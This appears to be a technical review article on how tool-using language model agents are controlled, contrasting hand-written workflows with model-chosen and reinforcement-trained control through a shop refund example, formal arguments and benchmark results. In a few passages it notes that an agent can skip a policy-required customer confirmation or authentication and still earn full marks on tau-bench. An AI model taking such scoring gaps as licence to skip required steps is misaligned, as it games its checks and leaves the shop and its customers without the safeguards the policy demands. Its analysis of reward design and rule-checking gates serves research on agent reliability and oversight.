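# Hard-coded Workflows and Learned Control in Tool-using Language Model Agents

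## Fixed workflows and model-chosen steps

A tool-using language model agent is software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues. The model can only write text, so it affects things outside the conversation through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, typically a function name with its arguments, which the surrounding program reads and runs. The function might search the web, query a database, execute a script or move money. Few useful tasks end after one call, and the right second call usually depends on what the first one returned. The work therefore takes many turns, and a customer or colleague often adds something partway through.

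A tool-using agent needs some way to decide which tool to use next, what to do after an error and when to stop. A programmer can write these decisions down beforehand, or the model can make them during the task. Developers can train the model to make them well by rewarding runs that end in the right result. The choice between these approaches affects how often the system succeeds and how well the people responsible for it can predict what it will do and explain what it did.

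### Action, result, next action

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the process down as a loop. At step *t* there is a history *hₜ*, which holds the task, every action so far and whatever each action brought back. A policy π turns the history into probabilities over the possible next actions:

*aₜ* ∼ π( · | *hₜ*, *mₜ* )

Here *mₜ* is any memory, such as a running summary, that the system keeps besides the raw history. An action is either a tool call or a Finish action that contains the final answer. After a tool call, the environment returns feedback, such as a record, some text or an error code. The call may also change the environment. For example, issuing a refund changes a shop's database, while looking up an order does not. The system appends the action and the feedback to the history, and the loop starts again. A trajectory is the complete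 record of one run, from the first action to the final answer.

Xu and colleagues use a language model with trained parameters as the policy π, but the definition doesn't require one. Thirty lines of if-statements also map a history to a next action, giving one action probability 1 and all the others 0. A hand-written program and a neural network can both serve as π, so it makes sense to ask which is the better policy.

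### One refund under three kinds of control

Suppose an online shop wants to automate refunds. It has four tools, which look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund and escalate a case to a human employee. It also has a standard operating procedure (SOP), which is a set of written instructions for a recurring task. The steps are to find the order, confirm that the policy allows a refund, issue the refund, and escalate anything irregular.

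In a fixed workflow, program code written beforehand sets the order of the steps, the branches and the stopping rule. The refund procedure becomes a small state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by explicit rules:

```
state ← LOOK_UP;  tries ← 0
repeat until state = DONE:
  case LOOK_UP:   order ← look_up_order(id)
                  state ← CHECK if order found, else ESCALATE
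  case CHECK:     verdict ← check_policy(order, request)
                  state ← REFUND if verdict = "allowed", else ESCALATE
  case REFUND:    result ← issue_refund(order.payments[0], amount)
                  tries ← tries + 1
                  if result = ok:     state ← DONE
                  else if tries < 2:  state ← REFUND
                  else:               state ← ESCALATE
  case ESCALATE:  escalate(id, request)
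                  state ← DONE
```

A model can still do work within a step, such as finding the order number in a rambling email or judging whether "arrived in pieces" counts as damage under the policy. But the code determines the next step, so anyone who reads it can confirm that every payment must first pass the check and that the program never attempts a refund more than twice.

The workflow is still fixed even with the retry. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people design and optimise such workflows, uses almost the same example. It counts a rule to retry once after a failure as static if the rule's author put it in the template in advance. The survey distinguishes the template from the execution trace, the log of what happened in one run. If one customer's refund fails once and then goes through, and another's works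 immediately, the two runs leave different traces but use the same template.

The second version hands the choice of step to the model:

```
history ← SOP text + tool descriptions + customer's message
for step = 1 to 20:
    action ← model(history)
    if action is a closing message:  send it and stop
    result ← run(action)
    history ← history + action + result
escalate(history)
```

This is model-chosen control, in which the model picks the next step while the task runs. The SOP is now in the prompt instead of the program, so the program no longer enforces it. The state machine cannot pay before it checks. In the loop, if the model chose to pay first, the program would make the payment even though this breaks the written instructions.

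The third version runs exactly the same loop. The difference lies in the model, which has first gone through a procedure like this one:

```
repeat many times:
    case   ← a simulated customer, order and request
    runs   ← several runs of the loop above on that case
    scores ← how well each run's final database matches the correct one
    adjust the model so that actions from high-scoring runs become likelier
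```

The procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, and it is end-to-end because the score depends on the result of the whole task and nobody prescribes the intermediate steps. Learned control is model-chosen control in which the model learned its policy by training on examples or outcomes of multi-step tool use.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests agents in a shop much like this one, with simulated customers, retail tools and a written policy, and scores mainly the final state of the database. One of its tasks counts as solved if the only change is the return of a particular item to a particular credit card and the agent's replies contain two correct figures. *τ-bench* notes that an agent could skip the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still get full marks. Process adherence is therefore a separate notion, the degree to which a run carried out the prescribed steps, whatever its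 final answer. *SENTINEL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method tested on the retail tasks of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, also scores a small part of the process. A run loses 0.5 of its reward if the agent changes an order without first completing the authentication that the policy requires.

Even a good score contains little information about which turn earned it when it is given only at the end of a long conversation. Rewards for individual turns are an obvious remedy, but Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that naively designed ones lowered a customer-service agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points.

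### An order with two payments

Suppose a customer paid for an $80 order with $50 on a credit card and $30 from a gift card. The designer of the state machine didn't anticipate this and wrote `order.payments[0]`, which selects the first payment on file, here the credit card.

If the customer returns everything, the workflow tries to refund $80 to a card that was charged only $50. A payment system that caps each refund at the amount paid by that method will reject the request. The workflow repeats the identical call, fails again and escalates, which is clumsy but safe. If the customer returns a single $25 item, the amount is under the cap, so the refund succeeds and the workflow stops. Because of the same missing branch, the money may have gone to the wrong payment method, but there is no error to reveal it. On the e-commerce platform Shopify, for instance, a partial refund goes to the gift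 card first unless the merchant changes the split, and Shopify's *Refunding orders* warns that merchants cannot reverse a refund once they have initiated it.

Commercial software has gaps in the same place. Merchants who use the website builder Wix cannot refund an order with more than one payment method from the normal Orders tab. Wix's *Refunds for Orders with Multiple Payment Methods* directs them to another screen, after which they can return and manually mark the order as refunded. Wix's designers knew about this case and provided a workaround. The shop's designer could improve on it by looping over the payments, starting with the gift card, and capping the refund to each. The designer would then also have to anticipate the case where the first refund succeeds and the second fails.

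*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a review of 58 systems that answer questions from tables of data, points out that a fixed design assumes in advance how the steps depend on one another. A system that does all its retrieval first cannot fetch a table whose relevance emerges only during the analysis. Most of the systems in the review still use fixed control, which has advantages. Each step receives known inputs, so developers can test and tune it alone, and people can trace the system's behaviour more easily.

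The model loop does not hard-code `payments[0]`. Both payments are in the history when the model fills in the arguments of the refund call, and it may split the money correctly at the first attempt. If it tries to refund $80 to the card instead, the refusal comes back as text, and the model can then refund $50 to the card and $30 to the gift card. Developers don't have to write that branch, but without a rule excluding the alternatives, the model might refund only $50 and message the customer that the matter is closed. The $25 return is harder because no error would reveal a wrong choice. The outcome depends on whether the SOP text mentions gift cards and whether the model applies it, so two customers with identical orders could be treated differently.

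The benefit of training here depends on the simulated cases and the scoring. Suppose the cases include split payments and the score compares the amount returned to each payment method. Runs with the right split then score higher, so training makes that split more likely. If the score compares only the total, a run that returns $25 to the wrong card still gets full marks, and training reinforces the mistake. If the cases include no split payments, the agent has to rely on whatever carries over from the other cases. *SENTINEL* uses different users, orders and products for training and evaluation but keeps the tools and policies the same. Its evaluation therefore tests the agent on new customers under familiar rules, but not on a kind of order that the rules never covered.

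### Three separate questions

Descriptions of these systems tend to conflate three questions: what chooses the next step at run time, whether it was trained to make that choice, and who or what wrote the workflow, if there is one. The answers can vary independently.

In a prompted agent, the model picks the steps, and only the text in its prompt prepares it for the shop's procedure. Such a model is not clearly untrained. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, with its o3 model, and Moonshot, with K2, made tool use part of training itself. A shop that only prompts a model like these gets one with plenty of training in tool use but none with the shop's own tools. This is already learned control by the definition above, but a trained agent in the narrower sense has been trained on the shop's own task of handling refunds.

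Developers can also train a controller, a separate component that directs other models or tools but does not do the task itself. Sang and colleagues give the example of AI-SearchPlanner, where a small trainable planner decides which searches to run and in what order, while a large model with frozen parameters answers the question. The shop could likewise train a small model to choose among its four tools and have a larger one write the letters to customers. The argument for this is that errors in formatting a call no longer obscure the training signal about which call to make.

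Software can also design workflows. AFlow, one of many such systems that Yue and colleagues cover, uses tree search to explore possible arrangements of steps, tests them and keeps those that score well. The best one then runs as a fixed workflow. FlowReasoner uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a new workflow for each request. Yue and colleagues class this as dynamic, because the structure is created only when the request arrives. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a blog post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, classes a plan that runs without deviation as an AI-written workflow, and reserves the word "agentic" for systems that can revise the plan midway. The blog's distinction is more useful for the order with two payments, because a model that plans from the customer's message alone, before anyone has looked up the order, is missing the same details as the human designer.

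Under hybrid control, code determines some decisions and the model makes the rest. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to customer service. The model chooses every step. Code copies the records the model has read into a structured ledger, and before any call that would change something, such as issuing a refund, a gate checks the call against hand-written rules. The gate can let the call through, return it to the model with the rule it broke, or block it. It never picks a tool or repairs an argument. One of its twelve retail rules requires refunds to go to a payment method that appears in the observed records. This rule would stop a refund to an unrelated card. It would not by itself stop the $25 from going to the credit card ahead of the gift card, since both are on record, so a gate can miss the unforeseen case just as the state machine did.

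The benefit in their tests was also uneven. With the ledger and gate, the model Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% on retail tasks but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% on telecom tasks. Telecom is the only one of the four domains where the simulated customer can also change the system's state. Stale records may partly explain the drop, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

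A workflow can also send simple refunds down a scripted branch and pass only the difficult ones to a model. Alternatively, the shop can put the whole payment routine, including its caps and gift-card rule, into one tool. The model then decides whether to refund but cannot get the split wrong.

| Design | Who picks the next step | Training for that choice | Who wrote the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
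| Hand-written state machine | Code | None | A person |
| Workflow found by search (AFlow) | Code | None; the search tuned the layout | A search procedure |
| Workflow written for each request (FlowReasoner) | Code, once the plan exists | The model trained at writing plans | A model |
| Prompted agent | The model | General tool use at most | No workflow; a person wrote the prompt |
| Trained agent | The model | Yes, on whole tasks | No workflow |
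| Trained controller (AI-SearchPlanner) | A separate planner model | Yes, for the planner only | No workflow |
| Model loop with a rule-checking gate | The model, subject to code | Optional | A person wrote the checks |

### Where the terms come from

The current vocabulary comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. It defines workflows as systems that run models and tools through "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The field needed shared definitions. Simon Willison welcomed the post in a note of the same title because most people who talked about agents seemed to assume that everyone else shared their definition.

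Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents only by what picks the next step, not by how the model was trained. It recommends the simplest solution that works, with workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. Its examples of both involve refunds. Sorting refund requests into their own process is an example of a workflow, while customer support that includes issuing refunds is a natural fit for agents. The boundary is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In one of the listed workflow patterns, a central model breaks up a task and assigns pieces that no one defined beforehand, which is, strictly speaking, closer to an agent.

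In 2025, Sang and colleagues divided systems differently, into "pipeline-based" and "model-native". In a pipeline-based system, the action is *a* = *f*(π), where π is the model's own policy and *f* is handcrafted logic that constrains it. In a model-native system, the agent's policy is π itself, and developers have trained planning and tool use into the model's parameters. Because *f* can be either a coded workflow or a prompt, a model that runs freely in a loop but relies on its prompt to do so is an agent by Anthropic's definition and pipeline-based by Sang and colleagues'.

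This affects how to interpret experiments. When a model-native system beats a pipeline, both may run the same loop around differently trained models, in which case the comparison doesn't test fixed workflows. Comparisons between agents and workflows may use the same unchanged model, so an agent's better result there wouldn't show anything about training. The survey's account is also a little inconsistent with its categories. It criticizes pipelines for treating the model as a passive tool, but it classifies prompt-based methods as pipelines while describing them as giving the model authority over its tool use.

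### The code that remains around a trained agent

In working systems, the agent's policy is never quite the same as the model's policy, because every agent runs inside a harness, a program that supplies the model with tools, manages its context and enforces limits. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for coding agents, and found the same seven subsystems in each, though some were vestigial. The part they call the agent loop controls when the agent stops and how it recovers from failures. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and a single tool, but it still limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex, at the other end of the range, combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. *Externalization in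 LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that agency lies in the coupling of model and harness, so the model alone is the wrong unit to study.

The third version of the refund system shows this on a small scale. Its model may have learned every step from outcomes, but a person chose the four tools, set the limit of twenty steps and wrote the line that escalates when the limit is reached. In the notation of Sang and colleagues, there is still an *f* around π, but it is simpler than the state machine. They also expect the outer layer to remain, but to do less to compensate for what the model cannot do and more to provide tools, identity checks and monitoring.

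Fixed and learned control therefore differ in degree. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and says, without giving a count, that most production systems combine the two. It recommends deciding for each step whether the model or code should control it. The shop could let the model choose which questions to ask an unhappy customer and still enforce in code the rule that refunds to a payment method can't exceed the amount charged to it.

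## What theory says about rules and learned policies

The state machine and the trained model in the refund example are both policies, so the same mathematics describes them. It shows that the best policy with a free choice of steps is never worse than the best fixed workflow. A particular trained model may still do worse than a particular workflow, depending on how many requests the workflow's author anticipated, how often the model errs, and how close training gets to the best policy.

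### The decision problem

Researchers usually model a multi-turn tool task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes decisions step by step while seeing only part of the situation. At step *t*, the world is in state *sₜ*. The agent receives observation *oₜ* and takes action *aₜ*, and the world moves to state *sₜ₊₁* with probability *P*(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*). *ProgAgent* (2026), which treats tool use as writing code, splits the state into the environment (databases, files and tools) and the interaction history. A checking program gives a pass-or-fail reward at the end.

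In the shop, for example, the way the customer paid stays hidden until the agent looks up the order.

The value of a policy is its average reward over all requests and all randomness in the run:

*J*(π) = E[ *R*(τ) ], where τ is a trajectory produced by π

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains tool-calling agents on this objective, using only the final reward of each run.

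A fixed workflow is one policy for this problem. Let *F* be the set of workflows that a person could reasonably write with the shop's four tools, and *A* the set of all policies that use those tools. Every workflow in *F* is also in *A*. A program could in principle list a response to every possible history, so *F* is smaller than *A* only because people write programs of limited size.

### A larger set of policies

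It follows at once that

max *J*(π) over *A* ≥ max *J*(π) over *F*

because the best workflow is itself a member of *A*.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *FlowSteer* to defend multi-turn decisions over single-turn ones. Their system trains a small model to design workflows that a separate model then runs. The designer makes one edit per turn, such as adding a verification step, and a program called the canvas returns errors and suggested repairs. A single-turn designer must write the whole workflow without this feedback. Zhang and colleagues argue that a multi-turn designer can always stop after its first turn, so its options include every single-turn strategy, and its best strategy must do at least as well as the best single-turn one.

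The proof skips a step here. Each edit adds only one step to the workflow, so a multi-turn designer that stops after the first turn hasn't written the workflow that a single-turn designer would produce. The argument works if the multi-turn designer has enough turns to build that same workflow one edit at a time and ignores the feedback.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on average, feedback never raises an ideal reasoner's chance of being wrong. This reasoner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the solution it considers most likely. Its chance of being wrong after *t* turns is 1 − max *qₜ*(*z*), where *qₜ*(*z*) is the probability it gives to solution *z*. A language model is not an ideal reasoner, and a misleading error message can make its next choice worse.

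FlowSteer's results illustrate the difference between having more options and choosing well among them. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, AFlow's workflow search scored 83.2%. FlowSteer's multi-turn designer scored 64.1% without reinforcement learning and 84.4% with it, using the same model to run the workflows. The untrained designer was 19 points behind AFlow, and the trained one was about one point ahead, which is too small a lead to mean much on 128 problems. On the competition mathematics problems of MATH, the trained designer's lead was larger, at 81.3% against 70.3%.

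### Where training falls short

Write π\* for the best policy in *A*, π̂ for the policy that training actually produces, and *w* for the workflow that the shop actually has. Then

*J*(π̂) − *J*(*w*) = [ *J*(π\*) − *J*(*w*) ] − [ *J*(π\*) − *J*(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the most that better control could add to this workflow, and the second is what training failed to capture. Neither can be negative, and the trained policy outperforms the workflow only if the first is larger than the second. The inclusion argument does not cover the second bracket.

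Training can fall short even with a perfect reward. It changes a model in small steps and can stall at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would work better. Training data may also contain few examples of rare cases. If one request in a hundred involves a split payment, 500 simulated requests will include about five.

When a reward arrives only at the end, training also has to divide the credit among the steps. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, say that this sparse, delayed feedback limits the training of a model that directs sub-agents. Their sub-agents can ask for different instructions or tools partway through, and the training method traces each request back to the earlier decision that made it necessary. A related difficulty, described in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026),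 is that the agent sees only a limited window of its history and has no direct measure of its progress.

The reward may also omit something the designer cared about, so a higher *J* isn't necessarily an improvement. For example, a policy can get the best possible score on τ-bench without asking for the required customer confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues guard against shortcuts with hand-written rules. FlowSteer's reward is

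*R* = −1 + *S* + (*C* if *S* = 1, otherwise 0)

where *S* scores the structure of the workflow from 0 to 1 and *C* scores the answer. The structural checks look for a verification step, a final formatting step, at least three different operations, and a loop, branch or parallel section. A correct answer from a bare workflow therefore earns less than a wrong answer from a well-formed one. This also penalises a designer that stops after one turn, which is the option that the inclusion argument relies on.

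### Coverage against accumulated error

Suppose the shop's workflow covers 90% of requests and succeeds on 98% of those. If the requests it doesn't cover count as failures, its overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%.

A model that chooses its own steps can attempt every request. Suppose each request takes six decisions, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability *p*⁶. To match the workflow's success rate, it needs a *p* of about 97.9%, or about 99.0% if each request takes twelve decisions.

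A model can often recover from an error, for example when a payment system rejects a bad refund. If the model gets each decision right on the first attempt with probability *p*, and notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, each decision ends up right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

| Accuracy per decision | No repair | Half of errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
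| 95% | 73.5% | 85.9% | 94.1% |
| 98% | 88.6% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 97.0% | 98.8% |

At 95% accuracy, the model overtakes the workflow once it repairs about 59% of its errors. If it repairs 80%, its success rate is 94.1%, but this drops to 83.8% if it also wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions. If it leaves correct decisions alone but one of the six decisions is a refund that the shop can't reverse, repairing 80% of the errors in the other five gives a success rate of 90.3%.

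The success rate also depends on whether errors are independent. With six decisions at 95% accuracy each and no repair, it could be anywhere from 70%, if the errors all fall in different runs, to 95%, if they all fall in the same runs. Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing request makes errors more likely at every step. Clustering makes *p*⁶ too pessimistic, but it also makes retries less useful, since a model that misreads a request once may well misread it again.

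The model's failures are also more serious, because they may include refunds to the wrong card. Most of the workflow's failures are requests it doesn't cover, which it can pass to an employee if it detects them. A hybrid could do better than either alone. If the workflow handles the 90% of requests it covers and a model that gets 95% of decisions right handles the rest, the total success rate is 88.2% + 7.4%, or about 95.6%. That assumes the shop can tell the two groups apart and that the model does as well on unusual requests as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic.

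### Is model control a category error?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that better models won't solve accumulated error. They distinguish work that must run exactly as specified, such as loops, branches and ordering, from work that needs judgement, such as summarising a text. Programming languages do the first kind of work exactly, whereas a language model draws its outputs from a probability distribution, including the outputs that determine the next step. Qi and colleagues call it a "category error" to give such a system control of a loop.

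Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model that controls the loop may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line `for` loop can't make any of these mistakes. At 95% accuracy per page, the model would handle all eight correctly only 66% of the time.

The loop has a guarantee for inputs that nobody has tested, and the model lacks one even without random sampling. With greedy decoding, the model always picks its most likely next token, which removes the randomness apart from small numerical differences between runs, but it might then miss the fifth page every time. The loop's guarantee covers only the execution of the code, so the shop's program can execute `payments[0]` perfectly and still refund the wrong card.

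Validators weaken the argument further. Qi and colleagues reply that forcing a model's output into a valid format doesn't ensure that its decision is correct. That is true, but a program can check much more than format. For example, it could keep a list of the eight pages and reject any report until each has a summary. The model would still choose every step, but no report could go out with the fifth page missing. The program couldn't ensure that the model ever finishes, so it would also need a step limit and a fallback.

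Qi and colleagues also say that retries lower the error rate per step without bounding the error over a long run. This is right if the model decides when to retry, but if code retries whenever a reliable check detects failure, the error over the whole run can be bounded. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each attempt fails 5% of the time independently, and code allows four attempts per step. The chance that any step fails all four is at most 1,000 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.6%. The number of attempts per step needed to keep this chance fixed grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. The bound depends on the check being reliable and the attempts being independent.

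A model can also write the loop itself. *ProgAgent* contrasts direct tool calls, which the model makes one at a time, with programmatic calls, which it makes through code. A model that writes a `for` loop over the eight addresses has to get one decision right instead of eight. Qi and colleagues object that the program is still a sampled plan, and that the computer will execute it even if it is wrong. But a person can review the program, or a test can check it, before it runs.

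The case for hard-coded rules is strongest where an action must happen exactly *n* times and a mistake is hard to undo. A company that pays 5,000 salaries should loop over the payroll in code. Relying on a model to track whom it has already paid adds risk without benefit, since there is nothing to decide. A check that must always come before a payment should also be written in code.

Qi and colleagues separately argue that a model in charge of the loop has to reread a growing record of everything it has done. In their design, each model call sees only the chain of functions that led to it and short summaries of finished calls. They say the length of this context depends on the depth of the chain, not the number of steps. This somewhat understates how much the context can grow, because a loop over 1,000 pages would still leave 1,000 summaries in the context of the function that runs it.

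Their thesis is narrower than "category error" suggests. They accept that a model may be the better controller for exploratory work with no known structure. Their programs can also query a model for the next stage and branch on its answer, so the model still makes some control decisions, choosing among options defined in code. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) presents the milder view that fixed stages suit tasks whose structure is stable and known in advance, where they reduce variance and make debugging easier.

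Qi and colleagues also report an 86.8% success rate on three domains of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. This shows that the design can work well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the loop into code, because Qi and colleagues took the baseline from the leaderboard instead of running the same agent with only its control changed.

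### The bitter lesson

By contrast, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concludes in *The Bitter Lesson*, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. In his view, researchers who treat computation as fixed build in human knowledge to get improvements in the shorter term. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the general methods that keep succeeding.

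When the argument is applied to agents, a hand-written workflow counts as built-in human knowledge and end-to-end training counts as the general method. A workflow improves when someone edits it, while a trained policy can improve with more simulated runs. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that manual workflows need continuous human effort to maintain and adapt.

Sutton's claim generalises from the history of research and concerns the long run. A shop that needs a refund system this year may reasonably prefer the short-term gain. The claim also depends on having a reward that extra computation can improve. Some workflow rules, such as Shopify's gift-card-first default, are company choices rather than facts a model could discover. More simulated refunds won't teach a model such a rule unless the score or the prompt reflects it.

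The lesson also applies more to who or what designs the control than to what runs it. AFlow uses search to write fixed workflows, so it fits Sutton's advice even though code picks the next step at run time. Where the right procedure is already known, as with the payroll loop, there are no control errors left for more computation to remove.

In LLM-as-Code, Qi and colleagues assume that someone knows the right structure and that the priority is to run it exactly. Advocates of learned control, who draw on the bitter lesson, assume that the structure is unknown or will change, and that they have a good reward, enough computation and time to use it. Each set of assumptions can hold for different parts of the same refund system.

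### Decisions that pay off only together

More computation also helps only if the training method can find the better policy. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) study an orchestrator, a controller that chooses which worker to call, which earlier outputs the worker may read, and when to stop. They prove that a standard way of assigning credit can miss improvements that require several decisions to change at once.

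One of their examples has two agents that each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to adopt a new behaviour. The reward is 1 if both adopt it, −1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they adopt it with probabilities *x* and *y*, the expected reward is

*J* = 3*xy* − *x* − *y*

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.2, where *J* = −0.28. *J* falls to −0.52 if only one agent moves to 0.8, but rises to 0.32 if both do. Training that follows the local slope from this starting point pushes both probabilities to zero, so the agents never reach the joint improvement.

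Liu and Xiong's main theorem splits the difference between an old policy π and a new policy π′ into an exact, finite sum:

*J*(π′) − *J*(π) = *J*⁽¹⁾ + *J*⁽²⁾ + … + *J*⁽ᴴ⁾

Here *H* is the number of steps. For each action in a run, let ρ be its probability under π′ divided by its probability under π, so that ρ − 1 measures the change. The term *J*⁽¹⁾ sums the effects of single changes, each weighted by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average at that point. The term *J*⁽²⁾ covers pairs of decisions in the same run, multiplying their values of ρ − 1 and weighting the product by the later decision's advantage. Higher terms cover larger groups. In the example, *J*⁽¹⁾ = −0.48 and *J*⁽²⁾ = 1.08, which sum to the joint gain of 0.60.

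Common training methods use an objective based on *J*⁽¹⁾. Liu and Xiong prove that its gradient is correct at the current policy, so it gives the right direction for a very small step. It misses part of the curvature, which matters for steps of realistic size.

In the main theory, the workers stay fixed and the interactions are between the orchestrator's own decisions. An extension covers several agents that train together. Liu and Xiong construct two such problems in which each agent's separate effect is the same in both, but the agents' changes help each other in one problem and conflict in the other. A rule based only on these separate effects treats both problems the same way. On at least one of them, its expected loss is at least half of the gain available in the cooperative problem. This is a worst case constructed for the proof and doesn't show the typical loss.

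The number of interactions depends on how many decisions training can change. For a designer that writes a whole workflow in one decision, *J*⁽¹⁾ is exact. In a fixed pipeline where each trained agent acts once, only decisions by different agents can interact. When an orchestrator acts over many turns, all its decisions can interact. The extra turns therefore make the best policy harder to find, while also enlarging the set of policies in the inclusion argument.

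Longer runs also call for smaller updates. Suppose an update shifts at most 5% of the probability at each decision. With six decisions, Liu and Xiong's bound on the error from using *J*⁽¹⁾ alone is about 0.22 times the largest total reward a run can have, and including *J*⁽²⁾ reduces the bound to about 0.04 times that reward. With 30 decisions, both bounds are larger than the range of possible rewards, so they no longer limit the error in any useful way.

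Their experiments suggest that the effect matters in practice, at least for programming. On long-input versions of two coding benchmarks, dropping the pair term from their training method lowered scores by 17.3 points on MBPP and 7.2 on HumanEval. A step that tests and repairs code is useful only after another step has written some code. The full method used the test-and-repair step in every coding run, while the version without the pair term never proposed it and called a second programmer instead. On a mathematics benchmark, dropping the term did not change accuracy.

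Liu and Xiong's method accepts an update only if fresh runs show an improvement with high confidence. The guarantee covers only improvement over the previous policy, measured by the chosen reward, so the new policy may still not beat a good workflow. The guarantee also requires the old policy to have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. A fixed workflow never takes alternative actions, so a shop whose logs come only from its state machine can't use those logs to estimate what would have happened if a model had chosen differently. It would have to try other actions on some real requests or build a simulator.

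## Experiments that give one model both kinds of control

An experiment can measure whether a particular workflow or a particular model makes better decisions, which theory can't settle. The shop could run the same 500 refund requests through its state machine and its model loop, with the same model, tools and grading in both. If one system succeeds more often, the difference must come from whether code or the model chooses the steps.

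*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) describes an experiment with this design, in which only execution control varies. According to the paper, earlier work on agents had not established whether letting the model control execution brings any measurable benefit when everything else is equal.

Keeping everything else equal is hard. An agent that can try again after a failure gets more attempts than a workflow that runs once, and an agent with access to files can do things that a workflow without it can't. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends giving each agent the same model and tool interfaces. It also warns that equal running time doesn't mean an equal budget, because one system may use more tokens, processors or human attention in the same hour.

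Comparing the two kinds of control also requires a complete list of correct answers. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), a fixed sequence of steps recorded 158 datasets from a collection of papers, while an agent that could reflect and retry recorded 165 to 168. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether the extra records are an improvement.

### Freedom to pick steps and freedom to write code

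In *HALO*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of control on 52 tasks in nanophotonic design, the design of tiny structures that steer or filter light. Twenty tasks came from their laboratory's earlier projects, 21 came from descriptions of published devices, and 11 were open-ended versions of some of the published-device tasks. In each round, a model proposed a design, a simulator calculated how light would behave in it, and an evaluation program scored the result. A run could last up to five rounds or one hour.

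Under the fixed workflow, the model's only planning job in each round was to fill in a structured specification of the shapes, materials and light source. Code then checked the specification, ran the simulation and stopped if the design had succeeded. The structured agent used the same specification and simulation interface, but it could choose its own intermediate steps, read and write files, and keep notes. The coding agent had the same freedom and could also write and run its own simulation code.

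| Model | Fixed workflow: success | Successes per million tokens | Structured agent: success | Successes per million tokens | Coding agent: success | Successes per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% (27) | 0.835 | 11.6% (7) | 0.075 | 32.3% (18) | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5% (31) | 0.640 | 37.0% (21) | 0.172 | 33.8% (18) | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4% (34) | 0.785 | 65.6% (35) | 0.278 | 68.8% (36) | 0.405 |
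| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% (30) | 0.571 | 49.8% (27) | 0.272 | 54.7% (30) | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1% (38) | 2.327 | 68.9% (37) | 0.474 | 79.8% (43) | 0.604 |

Each percentage is the average of the success rates on the three groups of tasks, so the 11 open-ended tasks count as much as the 21 published devices. The number in brackets is how many of the 52 tasks were solved.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 27 tasks under the fixed workflow and only 7 as a structured agent. It could write a reasonable design but had trouble managing the rest of the run. In a separate test on variations of the laboratory tasks, its specifications were 93.2% accurate before any feedback. The failure records for all five models fit this explanation, since missing results and wrong simulation setups account for 63 of the structured agent's 133 failures but only 13 of the workflow's 100.

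With Claude Sonnet 4.6, letting the model choose its own steps made almost no difference, at 38 tasks solved against 37. The total rose to 43 only when the model could also write simulation code. The extra successes were all on published devices, where the coding agent solved 18 of 21 and the structured agent solved 12. Both solved 25 of the other 31 tasks. Some published devices may have been awkward to express in the structured specification, but the experiment doesn't test this.

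Zhang and colleagues ran each combination only once. The drop of 20 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be luck, but Sonnet's gain of six over the structured agent is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent samples. The scoring is also not fully uniform, because each model wrote the script that scored its own device. Optics experts checked the evaluator's notes, which reduces but does not remove the risk of lenient marking. Even the comparison that keeps the same simulation interface changes two things, because the structured agent gained a file system along with the ability to choose its steps.

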